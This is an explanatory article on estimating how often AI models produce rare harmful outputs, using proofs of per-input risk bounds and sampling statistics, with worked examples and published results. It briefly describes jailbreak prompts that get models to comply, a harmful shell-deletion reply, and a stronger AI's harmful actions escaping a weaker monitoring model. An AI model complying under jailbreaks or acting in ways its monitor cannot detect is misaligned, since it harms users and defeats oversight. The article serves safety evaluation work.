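# Estimating how often an AI model does rare harm, from proofs about single inputs and from sampling

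## What is being estimated, and why is neither proof nor testing enough?

Rare-harm estimation is the attempt to quantify how often an AI model will produce harmful outputs in real use, when such outputs are too rare to count directly. Researchers also call this low probability estimation or tail risk estimation. It draws on formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system cannot violate a stated property, and on the statistics of rare events, which infers the probability of a failure from samples. Most of the recent work concerns language models, which reply to a text prompt by generating one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

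*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites civil aviation's requirement that a safety-critical function such as flight control fail with a probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation. It also points out that no major framework for regulating AI states an acceptable failure probability, so a developer with a good estimate has no official figure to compare it with. The quantity being estimated needs an exact definition before anyone can argue about thresholds.

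### The definition

The deployment distribution, written D, is the probability distribution of inputs the model receives in real use. For a chat assistant, an input x is everything the model reads before it replies: the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, any attached documents and the user's latest message. Nobody can write D down, so developers approximate it with usage logs, a beta test or a benchmark. Many published figures are for a different distribution altogether. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) draws each token of an input independently from a fixed distribution, over hexadecimal characters in one case and Spanish tokens in another. This simplifies the mathematics but produces inputs unlike anything a user would type.

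An oracle is the fixed rule or classifier that decides whether an output counts as harmful. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) used a match against a list of leaked email addresses, a tool that flags insecure code, and a toxicity classifier. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model that scores each reply at one of five levels from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. With a cutoff of 0.5, the measured risk for the same model could only stay the same or rise. Every figure in this field, including those that come with a proof, is relative to an oracle. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a worse case, in which a weaker AI system acts as the oracle for a stronger one and cannot recognise some of the stronger system's harmful actions. The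 estimate could then be accurate about how often the oracle detects harm but badly wrong about how often harm occurs.

The per-input risk, p(x), is the probability that the model's output on input x is harmful according to the oracle. Angell and colleagues call it query risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability. The population risk, P, is the average of p(x) over inputs drawn from D:

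P = Σ D(x) · p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs and D(x) is the probability of receiving x.

In this formula, P accounts for two sources of randomness. The input is random because nobody knows what the next user will ask. The output is random because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and normally draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and harmful instructions another. A developer can remove the randomness in the output by always taking the most probable token (temperature 0, or greedy decoding), which makes the model deterministic and p(x) either 0 or 1. Wu and Hilton study that case. Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and study the randomness of the output, which matters because some prompts yield a harmful reply only after thousands of samples.

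### A model with four prompts

Suppose an assistant receives only four prompts, with these frequencies and risks. One of them, the jailbreak, is worded to get around the model's refusals.

| Prompt | Queries per million | p(x) | Expected harmful outputs per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a recipe | 889,990 | 0 | 0 |
| Question about a medicine dose | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
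| Question about mixing cleaning products | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Jailbreak | 10 | 1 in 5 | 2 |

Here, P = (0.1 × 0.00001) + (0.01 × 0.0001) + (0.00001 × 0.2) = 0.000004, or four in a million. The jailbreak makes up only ten queries in a million but accounts for half of the harm. The medicine question accounts for a quarter of the harm, even though 10,000 replies to it would probably all be harmless. A tester who looks only for alarming prompts will miss this harm.

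P also depends on the decoding setting. If the most probable reply to each prompt is harmless, then under greedy decoding every p(x) is 0 and so is P. Testing this assistant with greedy decoding therefore doesn't measure how often it does harm when it is served with random sampling.

P is different from the risk of the worst input, though people often confuse the two. The worst input's risk here is 0.2, which is 50,000 times P, and it would stay at 0.2 however rarely the jailbreak arrived. It is more useful than P to someone worried about an attacker who already knows the jailbreak, but it doesn't measure how much harm to expect from ordinary traffic.

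A different measure is the share of inputs that carry any risk at all, which is about 11% in the table. This share means little for a real language model, because the usual arithmetic gives every token a positive probability, so every prompt has at least a tiny chance of producing a harmful reply. The table's zero for the recipe is a simplification. Researchers therefore set a threshold. Wadhwa and colleagues count a prompt as risky when the model violates the oracle with a probability above 10%. By that standard only the jailbreak is risky, so the share is one in 100,000, and half of the expected harm comes from prompts not counted as risky.

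A simple inequality connects the two quantities. If a share s of inputs has a per-input risk above a threshold t, and the rest have at most t, then

t·s ≤ P ≤ s + t·(1 − s).

With the toy numbers and t = 0.1, P lies between one in a million and roughly one in ten. The upper limit is too loose to be useful for risks of around one in a million unless t is also about that small. In one of their tests, Wadhwa and colleagues found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of a set of adversarial prompts were risky for each of five models. P over that set is therefore at least 4.2%, but the result gives no useful upper limit. For a deterministic model, p(x) can only be 0 or 1, so the share of risky inputs equals P, which is probably why people confuse the two.

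### Why one in a million matters

The expected number of harmful outputs in n queries is n times P. At one million queries a day, a risk of one in a million means about one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one on any given day is lower, about 63% if the queries are independent, and over a week it passes 99.9%. (Angell and colleagues give the same example in a footnote but treat the chance and the expected number as equal, an approximation that works only when n times P is well below 1.)

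Real volumes are larger. Angell and colleagues put the traffic to language models at billions of queries a day, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) indicates the size of one company's audience. If a billion people each sent one query a day, a P of one in a million would mean a thousand harmful outputs daily, and a P of one in a billion would mean one. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the oracle counts as harm. A thousand rude replies may be a nuisance, but Alignment Research Center reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, and for that even one in a billion looks high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, work with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which they describe as computationally infeasible to estimate by plain sampling.

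### How far proof reaches

A test runs the model on one input. A verifier, a program that analyses the network's arithmetic, can prove that a property holds for every input in a region, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. The proved statement is called a certificate, and it has no sampling error.

The difficulty is that a certificate covers very little. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verifying networks built from the common ReLU unit is NP-complete, so a verifier that always reaches an answer may need time exponential in the size of the problem. Memory is a more ordinary obstacle. By their figures, the weights of one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes before the proof begins.

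The field's annual competition gives a fair picture of current practice. The largest network in its 2026 benchmarks was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). One benchmark is meant to push verifiers on transformers, the architecture behind language models. Its two networks have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the property to be verified concerns pixel changes of at most 1/255. The benchmark for classifying sentences uses a network of about 4,000 parameters. The language models in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments have between 4 and 70 billion parameters.

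Text makes verification harder because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, note that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try every prompt. The small models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about 7 × 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token prompts. However, a verifier that reads the weights might be able to check many prompts at once, and Agarwal and colleagues see room for progress on sets of prompts that have a compact formal description. No current verifier covers every input of a large language model.

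Wadhwa and colleagues use a narrower method that does work at scale. Their verifier, BEAVER, computes proved bounds on the per-input risk for one prompt at a time, taking about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks, with replies capped at 32 tokens. But calculating P from these bounds also requires the frequency of each prompt, which can only be learned by observing the traffic. Suppose a verifier finds the exact risk of the recipe, medicine and cleaning prompts in the table but cannot bound the risk of the jailbreak prompt. Without the frequencies, P could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With all four frequencies from the table, P must lie between 2 in a million, if the jailbreak never succeeds, and 12 in a million, if it succeeds every time.

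### What a clean test result means

Random testing accounts for the frequencies automatically. In each trial, a tester draws an input from D, lets the model reply once and applies the oracle. The trial fails with probability exactly P, regardless of the network's size.

A rare failure usually does not appear in the sample. A thousand queries drawn from the four-prompt distribution have about a 1% chance of including the jailbreak and a 0.4% chance of producing any harmful output. If a thousand teams each ran that test, about 996 would report a clean result, even though the assistant produces four harmful outputs a day at a million queries a day. These proportions are plausible, as Jones and colleagues observe that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily.

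A test with no failures rules out large values of P, and a shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper limit from the number of trials. The result doesn't show where P lies below that limit. Wu and Hilton give the example of probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, where a sample will almost always contain zero failures either way. At a billion queries a day, however, the larger probability means a failure about every ten days, while the smaller one means practically never.

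Red-teaming, or deliberately searching for failures, finds them faster but doesn't measure how often they occur under D. A successful attack shows that p(x) is above zero for one input, whose frequency is unknown. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the red team as a random process that generates inputs. The probability that it finds a failure is then well defined, even if it has found none. However, this probability is for inputs drawn from the red team's distribution, while a decision about release depends on D.

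### The form of an estimate

Proof alone does not establish how often the relevant inputs occur, and testing cannot measure failures too rare to appear in the sample. Every estimate of P below has a proved part, a sampled part and an assumption. The proved part is a certificate about particular inputs, or a theorem that turns counts into a bound. The sampled part measures how common the relevant inputs or failures are, and it holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95%. The assumption is that the sampled inputs resemble those in real use.

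*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) describes a method for assessing whether a model keeps behaving correctly when its inputs are randomly disturbed. The method draws examples independently from a distribution, calculates the fraction that earn an individual guarantee, and subtracts a margin for sampling error. The result applies to the whole distribution the examples came from, and the method assumes that this distribution matches the one users will generate. Jones and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly by setting the evaluation distribution equal to the deployment distribution, and they name a shift between the two as one way an evaluation can miss failures.

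More proofs, or more samples from the same source, do not remove this dependence. If someone posts the jailbreak from the table on a popular forum, its share of traffic might rise from ten queries in a million to ten thousand in a million, displacing recipe requests. P would then rise from 4 in a million to about 2,000 in a million, even though every certificate about the model would still be correct and the old sample would still be an accurate record of the old traffic.

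## What does a certificate for a single input prove?

A certificate proves a limit on harm as either the input or the model's reply varies. For a region certificate, the verifier proves that no input within a stated set, such as a ball around x, gives a harmful output. For an output certificate, the input is fixed and the model chooses its reply at random. The verifier proves a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the per-input risk. Most region certificates are for image classifiers and controllers, which give one answer per input, while output certificates suit language models.

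### Pushing bounds through a network

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses an example network small enough to check by hand. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each take any value from 0 to 1, so the region is a square centred on (0.5, 0.5). Two hidden neurons compute a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂. Each value passes through a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The output is the sum of the two results, which is 1 at the centre of the square. Suppose any output above 2.2 counts as harmful.

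Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, tracks lower and upper bounds through each layer. Here a lies between 0 and 2, and b between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs the ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, so the output lies between 0 and 3. This bound is correct but doesn't rule out harm, because 3 is above 2.2. It is loose because it adds the two maxima as if they could occur together, but a reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and b reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

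Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It replaces the bent ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. For b between −1 and 1, the line 0.5b + 0.5 is never below the ReLU, so the output is at most

x₁ + x₂ + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5,

which cannot exceed 2.5. The bound has improved, but 2.5 is still too high.

The remaining slack comes from b, whose sign depends on the input. Branch and bound treats the two signs separately. If b is positive, its ReLU leaves it unchanged and the output is 2x₁, which is at most 2. If b is negative, its ReLU gives 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. The output is below 2.2 in both cases, so the whole square is certified.

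A complete solver keeps splitting in this way until it has proved every case or found a harmful input. With k neurons of uncertain sign, there may be 2ᵏ cases. The bounds that take less compute can settle many cases at once, but they loosen with depth. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Its true output range is −33 to 18.89. Interval bounds give −56 to 32, which is 70% too wide, and CROWN, a widely used linear method, gives −42 to 24.3.

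A solver often runs out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample, which leaves the input undecided. An undecided input may still be safe. The rules of the annual verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe favour caution by awarding 10 points for a correct verdict and none for an undecided instance, and deducting 150 for a wrong verdict.

Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round at every step. Until 2026 the competition accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a small tolerance, so the judges could in principle accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it. The organisers now check inputs without tolerance, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an output very close to the boundary can still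 fall on either side depending on how it is computed. One entrant, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### How large a network these methods can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025. Eleven entered in 2026. The 2026 benchmarks include a 138-million-parameter image classifier that dates from the 2022 edition. Its tasks range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so a tool may handle the network on the easy tasks and fail on the hard ones. Athavale and colleagues say tools that verify a region around one input normally handle thousands of neurons. Their own tool attempts a harder guarantee, over all pairs of nearby inputs, and handles up to 500 ReLU neurons, compared with 15 for the previous best.

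Networks designed for certification can be much larger. A function has Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than K times d. For the two-neuron network above, K is 2. The output at the centre is 1.2 below the harmful level, so every input within 0.6 of the centre is safe. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that this takes a single run of the network. The disc of radius 0.6 misses the corners of the square, which are 0.71 from the centre. Branch and bound did certify those corners.

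The easy way to find K for an ordinary deep network is to multiply its layers' constants, which usually gives a huge number and hence a tiny radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by building layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, so the product stays at 1. They trained image classifiers with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. Their design leaves out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control, so the method cannot certify existing chatbots, which are built around attention.

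Region certificates have two other limits that a larger network would not remove. First, most of them prove only that the answer stays the same throughout the region. If the answer at the centre is wrong, the same wrong answer is certified for every input nearby, which is why Hu and colleagues count only inputs that the network classifies correctly as well as robustly. Second, prompts have no natural notion of a small change, whereas a photograph looks the same after a small change to every pixel. The network in the competition's sentence benchmark takes 30 numbers as input, and a ball around those numbers may not match any set of sentences that a reader would consider similar.

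### Certificates that rest on random noise

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the weights. The tester adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. If a noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability at least q, where q is above one half, then a standard theorem guarantees the same winner for every input within a distance of

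σ · Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The theorem works because shifting the cloud of noise a short way can move only a limited share of it across any boundary.

The tester cannot compute q and has to estimate it from the sample. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. With 99.9% confidence, q is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. The theorem is exact, but there is up to a 0.1% chance that a misleading sample made the certificate wrong. Over 10,000 such certificates, as many as ten could be wrong on average. The tester chooses this probability, and lowering it to one in a million shrinks the radius only to about 1.10.

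Smoothing only requires running the network, so it has no fixed limit on network size, but each certificate takes thousands of runs. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who deploys the original network instead has no guarantee about its behavior.

Marzari and colleagues put sampling inside the verifier instead. They run random inputs from the region through the network and use the lowest and highest values seen at each hidden neuron in place of proved limits. For one neuron, 662 samples give 99% confidence that this range covers at least 99% of the region. The tighter ranges let them certify perturbations up to 2.26 times as large as randomized smoothing could. However, a small part of the region may produce values outside these ranges. That may be tolerable if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker would search for that part.

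### Exploring the tree of replies

Unlike these methods, BEAVER, a verifier built by Wadhwa and colleagues, handles a model that draws its reply at random. It treats the possible replies to one prompt as a tree. The root is the empty reply, each branch adds a token, and a path that ends in the stop token is a complete reply. A forward pass (one run of the model) on a partial reply gives the probability of every next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model produces that text.

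BEAVER keeps a list of unresolved leaves, starting with the root, and repeatedly takes the most probable one. If the leaf is a complete reply, the oracle judges it harmful or harmless. If it is unfinished, BEAVER spends a forward pass to replace it with its continuations. At any moment,

l(x) = total probability of the replies judged harmful

u(x) = l(x) + total probability of the unresolved leaves.

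The leaves' probabilities always add up to 1, so these bounds hold no matter when the process stops. The lower bound treats everything unresolved as harmless, and the upper bound treats it all as harmful.

Wadhwa and colleagues use the example of a request for a shell command that lists the files in a folder. The oracle flags any reply that contains the command for deleting files (`rm`), the command for changing permissions (`chmod`) or the location of the password file. After the first forward pass, the most likely opening is `ls`, with a probability of 0.60. The others are `echo` at 0.15, `rm` at 0.12, `chmod` and `cat` at 0.05 each, and an empty reply at 0.03. The search then runs as follows, with their figures converted from the probability of a safe reply to that of a harmful one.

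| Forward passes so far | Leaf | Probability | Action or verdict | Bounds on p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty, unfinished | 1.00 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | `ls`, unfinished | 0.60 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la`, unfinished | 0.36 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la`, complete | 0.30 | harmless | 0 to 0.70 |
| 3 | `ls`, complete | 0.18 | harmless | 0 to 0.52 |
| 4 | `echo`, unfinished | 0.15 | expand | 0 to 0.52 |
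| 5 | `rm`, unfinished | 0.12 | expand | 0 to 0.52 |
| 6 | `echo ~`, unfinished | 0.10 | expand | 0 to 0.52 |
| 7 | `rm -rf`, unfinished | 0.10 | expand | 0 to 0.52 |
| 7 | `echo ~`, complete | 0.10 | harmless | 0 to 0.42 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home`, unfinished | 0.09 | expand | 0 to 0.42 |
| 8 | `rm -rf /home`, complete | 0.09 | harmful | 0.09 to 0.42 |

The search stops here because the user set a tolerance of 0.08 and no unresolved leaf has a probability above 0.06. The unresolved leaves still have a total probability of 0.33. Some of this is easy to resolve, because a reply that begins with `chmod` breaks the rule whatever follows. For an oracle of this type, BEAVER can judge a partial reply as soon as the forbidden word appears, which raises the lower bound to 0.17 and saves three forward passes.

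The best order is to expand the most likely leaf first. A continuation is never more probable than the text it continues, so any verifier that works leaf by leaf must expand every partial reply whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. The amount of computation therefore depends on how many such partial replies exist. When replies are long, almost all the probability is spread over replies too unlikely to examine one by one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 32-token reply has a probability of about 3%, but a particular 500-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻²³.

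### What BEAVER found on real models

Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five open-weight models, with 300 prompts for each of three tasks. They certify a prompt as risky if l(x) is above 10%, certify it as safe if u(x) is at most 10%, and otherwise leave it undecided. Each prompt combines a request with instructions that press the model to comply, so the counts below describe behaviour under attack, not ordinary use.

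| Model | Leaked email addresses (risky / safe / undecided) | Insecure code (risky / safe / undecided) | Toxicity (risky / safe / undecided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
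| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across the five models, 6% of cases are undecided for email addresses, 21% for toxicity and 46% for code. Email addresses are short, and the models concentrate their probability on a few of them, so about 19 forward passes per prompt were enough, compared with more than 1,100 for code.

Proving a prompt safe generally takes more work than proving it risky, because a safe verdict requires resolving at least 90% of the probability as harmless, while a risky verdict requires finding harmful replies with a total probability just above 10%. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the tolerance for Qwen3-4B on code from 0.01 to 0.0001, the number of prompts proved safe rose from 24 to 93, but the number proved risky rose only from 100 to 108. Many of the prompts left undecided at 0.01 were therefore safe by this standard. A tester who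 drops undecided prompts from the results, or counts them all as risky, will make this model look worse than it is. Counting them all as safe would miss the eight that turned out to be risky.

The researchers compared BEAVER with a verifier they built that samples complete replies and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many risky prompts on code and 7.6 times as many on toxicity, while the sampling verifier used 1.5 and 4.4 times as many forward passes. On email addresses, the two reached nearly the same verdicts, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many passes.

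This comparison makes sampling look weaker than it is. The sampling verifier's verdict has to be a proof, so it uses only the probabilities of the particular texts sampled, not how often harmful replies turn up. The budget of 2,500 forward passes allows about 78 replies of 32 tokens. Gemma-3-12B's average risk on the toxicity prompts is at least 68%, so about 53 of the 78 replies to a typical prompt would be toxic. With that count, an ordinary statistical test would show with very high confidence that the risk is above 10%. BEAVER's real advantage is that its verdict has no sampling error.

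### Why "safe" here still allows a lot of harm

At this threshold, a prompt certified as safe may produce a harmful reply one time in ten. If a million users sent that prompt, up to 100,000 could receive one. The medicine and cleaning questions in the four-prompt example would count as safe by a wide margin.

Lowering the threshold to one in a million would not help at present, because BEAVER's upper bounds don't go that low. BEAVER keeps the tree manageable by discarding the least likely tokens at each step and adding their probability to the unresolved total. This keeps the bounds sound, but u(x) can never fall below the discarded probability, which averages 2.4% on code and 1.8% on toxicity.

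Searching further narrows the gap between the bounds slowly. For Qwen3-4B on code, the average gap was 0.39 at a tolerance of 0.01, 0.25 at 0.001 and 0.15 at 0.0001, and each tenfold cut in the tolerance took about five times as many forward passes. If that trend continued, narrowing the gap to one in a million would take about 25 more such cuts. These output certificates can identify prompts on which a model often misbehaves, but they cannot yet show that misbehaviour on a prompt is rare in the sense that matters for a widely used model.

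### Proving only a lower bound

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the lower bound, which can be very small and still be exact. Its method searches the same tree but looks specifically for harmful replies. It first runs 64 harmful and 64 harmless example replies through the model and records the model's internal activations. The difference between the average activations of the two groups gives a direction associated with harm. The search then favours probable partial replies whose activations point in that direction. Whenever the oracle flags a partial reply, the algorithm adds that reply's probability to the running total and stops exploring beneath it.

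The proof holds even though the direction is only a heuristic. Each flagged text has a known probability, and p(x) is at least the sum of these probabilities, however the search found the texts. A poor heuristic finds fewer harmful replies and so gives a lower but still valid bound, which more computing can only raise.

Each experiment uses one prompt and gives the search and ordinary sampling a budget of 1,000 generated tokens each. These are four of the results at temperature 1, with the model restricted to its ten most likely tokens at each step.

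| Model | Harmful share of sampled replies | 95% confidence interval from sampling | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0 to 26% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one prompt | 8.6% | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Llama-3.1-8B, another prompt | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16.1% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first two rows, sampling found nothing, but the search proved that harm is possible. This is informative because a model restricted to ten tokens at each step might have been unable to produce a harmful reply. The search also yields the harmful replies, which a developer can use for further training.

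The last two rows show that the size of the bound is a poor guide to the size of the risk. Sampling found harm in several percent of replies, while the proved bounds were smaller by factors of around ten million and a hundred trillion. The bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for Phi-4 is therefore not evidence that harm is that rare.

For the same reason, this method can show that a prompt is unsafe but never that it is safe. If l(x) exceeds the developer's limit, the prompt is unsafe. If l(x) is below the limit, p(x) could still be anything from l(x) to 1, because the search doesn't count the probability of the harmless replies it finds. Showing that a prompt is safe requires an upper bound on p(x), which means accounting for nearly all of the probability.

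Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models. Their version certified 6 to 20 prompts per test as risky and none as safe, while BEAVER certified 8 to 47 as risky. These counts use the 10% threshold, but Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much smaller probabilities. The comparison therefore doesn't test the search on its intended task.

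### What a certificate depends on

An output certificate proves a claim about a particular oracle, and that oracle can be a poor stand-in for harm. The email oracle counts a reply as harmful only if it contains one of 3,294 listed addresses. It passes a reply containing a real address that isn't on the list, or a listed address written with "at" instead of "@". The code oracle checks for 64 patterns associated with insecure programming, and it passes insecure code that matches none of them. Wadhwa and colleagues note that no program can decide in general whether code is secure, so some gap between the oracle and actual harm is unavoidable.

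Oracles also label harmless replies as harmful. Nazeri and colleagues count a reply as harmful if it contains certain words, and one of their lists includes "fire" and "tunnel", so a refusal containing either word would count as harm. An oracle that reads only the reply will also miss harm that depends on the prompt, such as an adult dose of medicine given in answer to a question about a child. A tighter bound fixes none of these errors, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the oracle labels a reply harmful.

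A certificate also depends on the decoding setting. BEAVER's results hold at temperature 1, where the model draws each token with the probability it computed. Greedy decoding would lower p(x) in the shell-command example from at least 0.09 to 0, and raise p(x) to 1 for any prompt whose greedy reply is harmful. Nazeri and colleagues' bounds likewise apply to one temperature and one limit on the number of candidate tokens.

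Both methods also limit replies to a fixed length, 16 or 32 tokens for BEAVER and 128 for Nazeri and colleagues. Many real answers are hundreds of tokens long. BEAVER's toxicity test counts a reply as harmless if it is polite for its first 32 tokens and abusive afterwards.

This limit is more serious for models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled a chain and certified only the answer that followed it, so each certificate holds for that one chain. For one of the two models they tested, seven of ten toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. Refusals were also hard to certify. For the other model, 301 sampled chains ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could prove the answer safe after only one of them. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and each phrasing was too improbable on its own for BEAVER to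 examine.

A certificate covers only one set of weights. Any further training changes the probabilities, so the developer has to run the verifier again. An outsider cannot run it on a model available only through an interface that hides the next-token probabilities. Even with fixed weights, the computed probabilities vary slightly from run to run. Wadhwa and colleagues cite this variation as one reason that repeating a test with a larger budget moved as many as two prompts into or out of a category. The variation hardly matters at a threshold of 10%, but it could matter for a claim about one reply in a billion.

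## How small a probability can ordinary sampling bound?

Unlike the output certificates above, sampling works for replies of any length and doesn't require access to the model's weights. How small a risk it can rule out depends on how many replies the tester can generate and judge.

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials on inputs from D and finds no harm. If the population risk is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, and the 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

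(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

| Risk to rule out | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more trials, while ruling out a risk ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

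The 95% describes the procedure, which would give a clean result at most one time in twenty if the true risk were above 3/n. It is not the probability that this particular model's risk is below 3/n, because that also depends on how plausible a low risk was before the test.

### When some trials fail

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to k failures in n trials. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its lower limit is the value at which k or more would have a probability of 2.5%. For the upper limit, the equation is

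Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. Nazeri and colleagues used this interval for the sampling results in their experiments. With no failures it gives 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because it reserves half of the 5% for a lower limit. A developer who wants only an upper limit can put the full 5% on that side.

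If a million queries to the four-prompt assistant, whose true risk is four in a million, produce four harmful outputs, the 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 10.2 in a million, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 9.2 in a million. With n trials, the one-sided limit is 4.7/n for one failure, 6.3/n for two and 17/n for ten. A tester who wants to rule out a risk of one in a million while allowing for one failure therefore needs 4.7 million trials, compared with 3 million if no failures are allowed.

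### Averages of numbers between 0 and 1

Clopper-Pearson works only for yes-or-no outcomes. A tester may instead need to average a judge's scores, or the proved upper bounds u(x) from many prompts, as in the next section. The best-known tool for this is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent numbers between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the sample average by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = 3/(2ε²). For ε = 10⁻⁶ that is 1.5 × 10¹² samples, half a million times as many as the rule of three requires. After three million clean trials, Hoeffding's upper limit is about 7 in 10,000.

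The inequality is this weak because it doesn't depend on the variance. The bound has to be loose enough for a fair coin, which has a variance of 1/4, even when it is applied to an event that happens once in a million trials and has a variance of about one in a million.

An empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance V measured in the sample. In one standard form, with 95% confidence, the true average is at most

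sample average + √(2V · ln 40 / n) + 7 · ln 40 / (3(n − 1)).

If every observation is 0, the first two terms are zero and the third is about 8.6/n. Ruling out a probability of one in a million then takes 8.6 million trials, which is feasible wherever 3 million would be.

Betting-based bounds can do better. To test whether the average could be as high as m, we imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the observations will be low. Each observation X multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(m − X), where λ is the size of the bet. If the true average is m or more, these bets do not make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 dollars therefore rules out m with 95% confidence.

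With the largest permitted bet, λ = 1/(1 − m), the gambler reaches 20 dollars after exactly the number of clean trials in the rule of three, but loses everything if a single trial fails. A bet of λ = 0.5 is safer because a failure only halves the money. For m = 10⁻⁶, the gambler then needs 6 million clean trials to reach 20 dollars, plus another 1.4 million to recover from each failure.

### Draws that are not independent

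All of these bounds assume independent trials. Turns in the same conversation are not independent, since a model that has complied with one harmful request may be more likely to comply with the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability for independent tasks and leaves out long-context and agentic work, in which one task affects the next through memory or tools.

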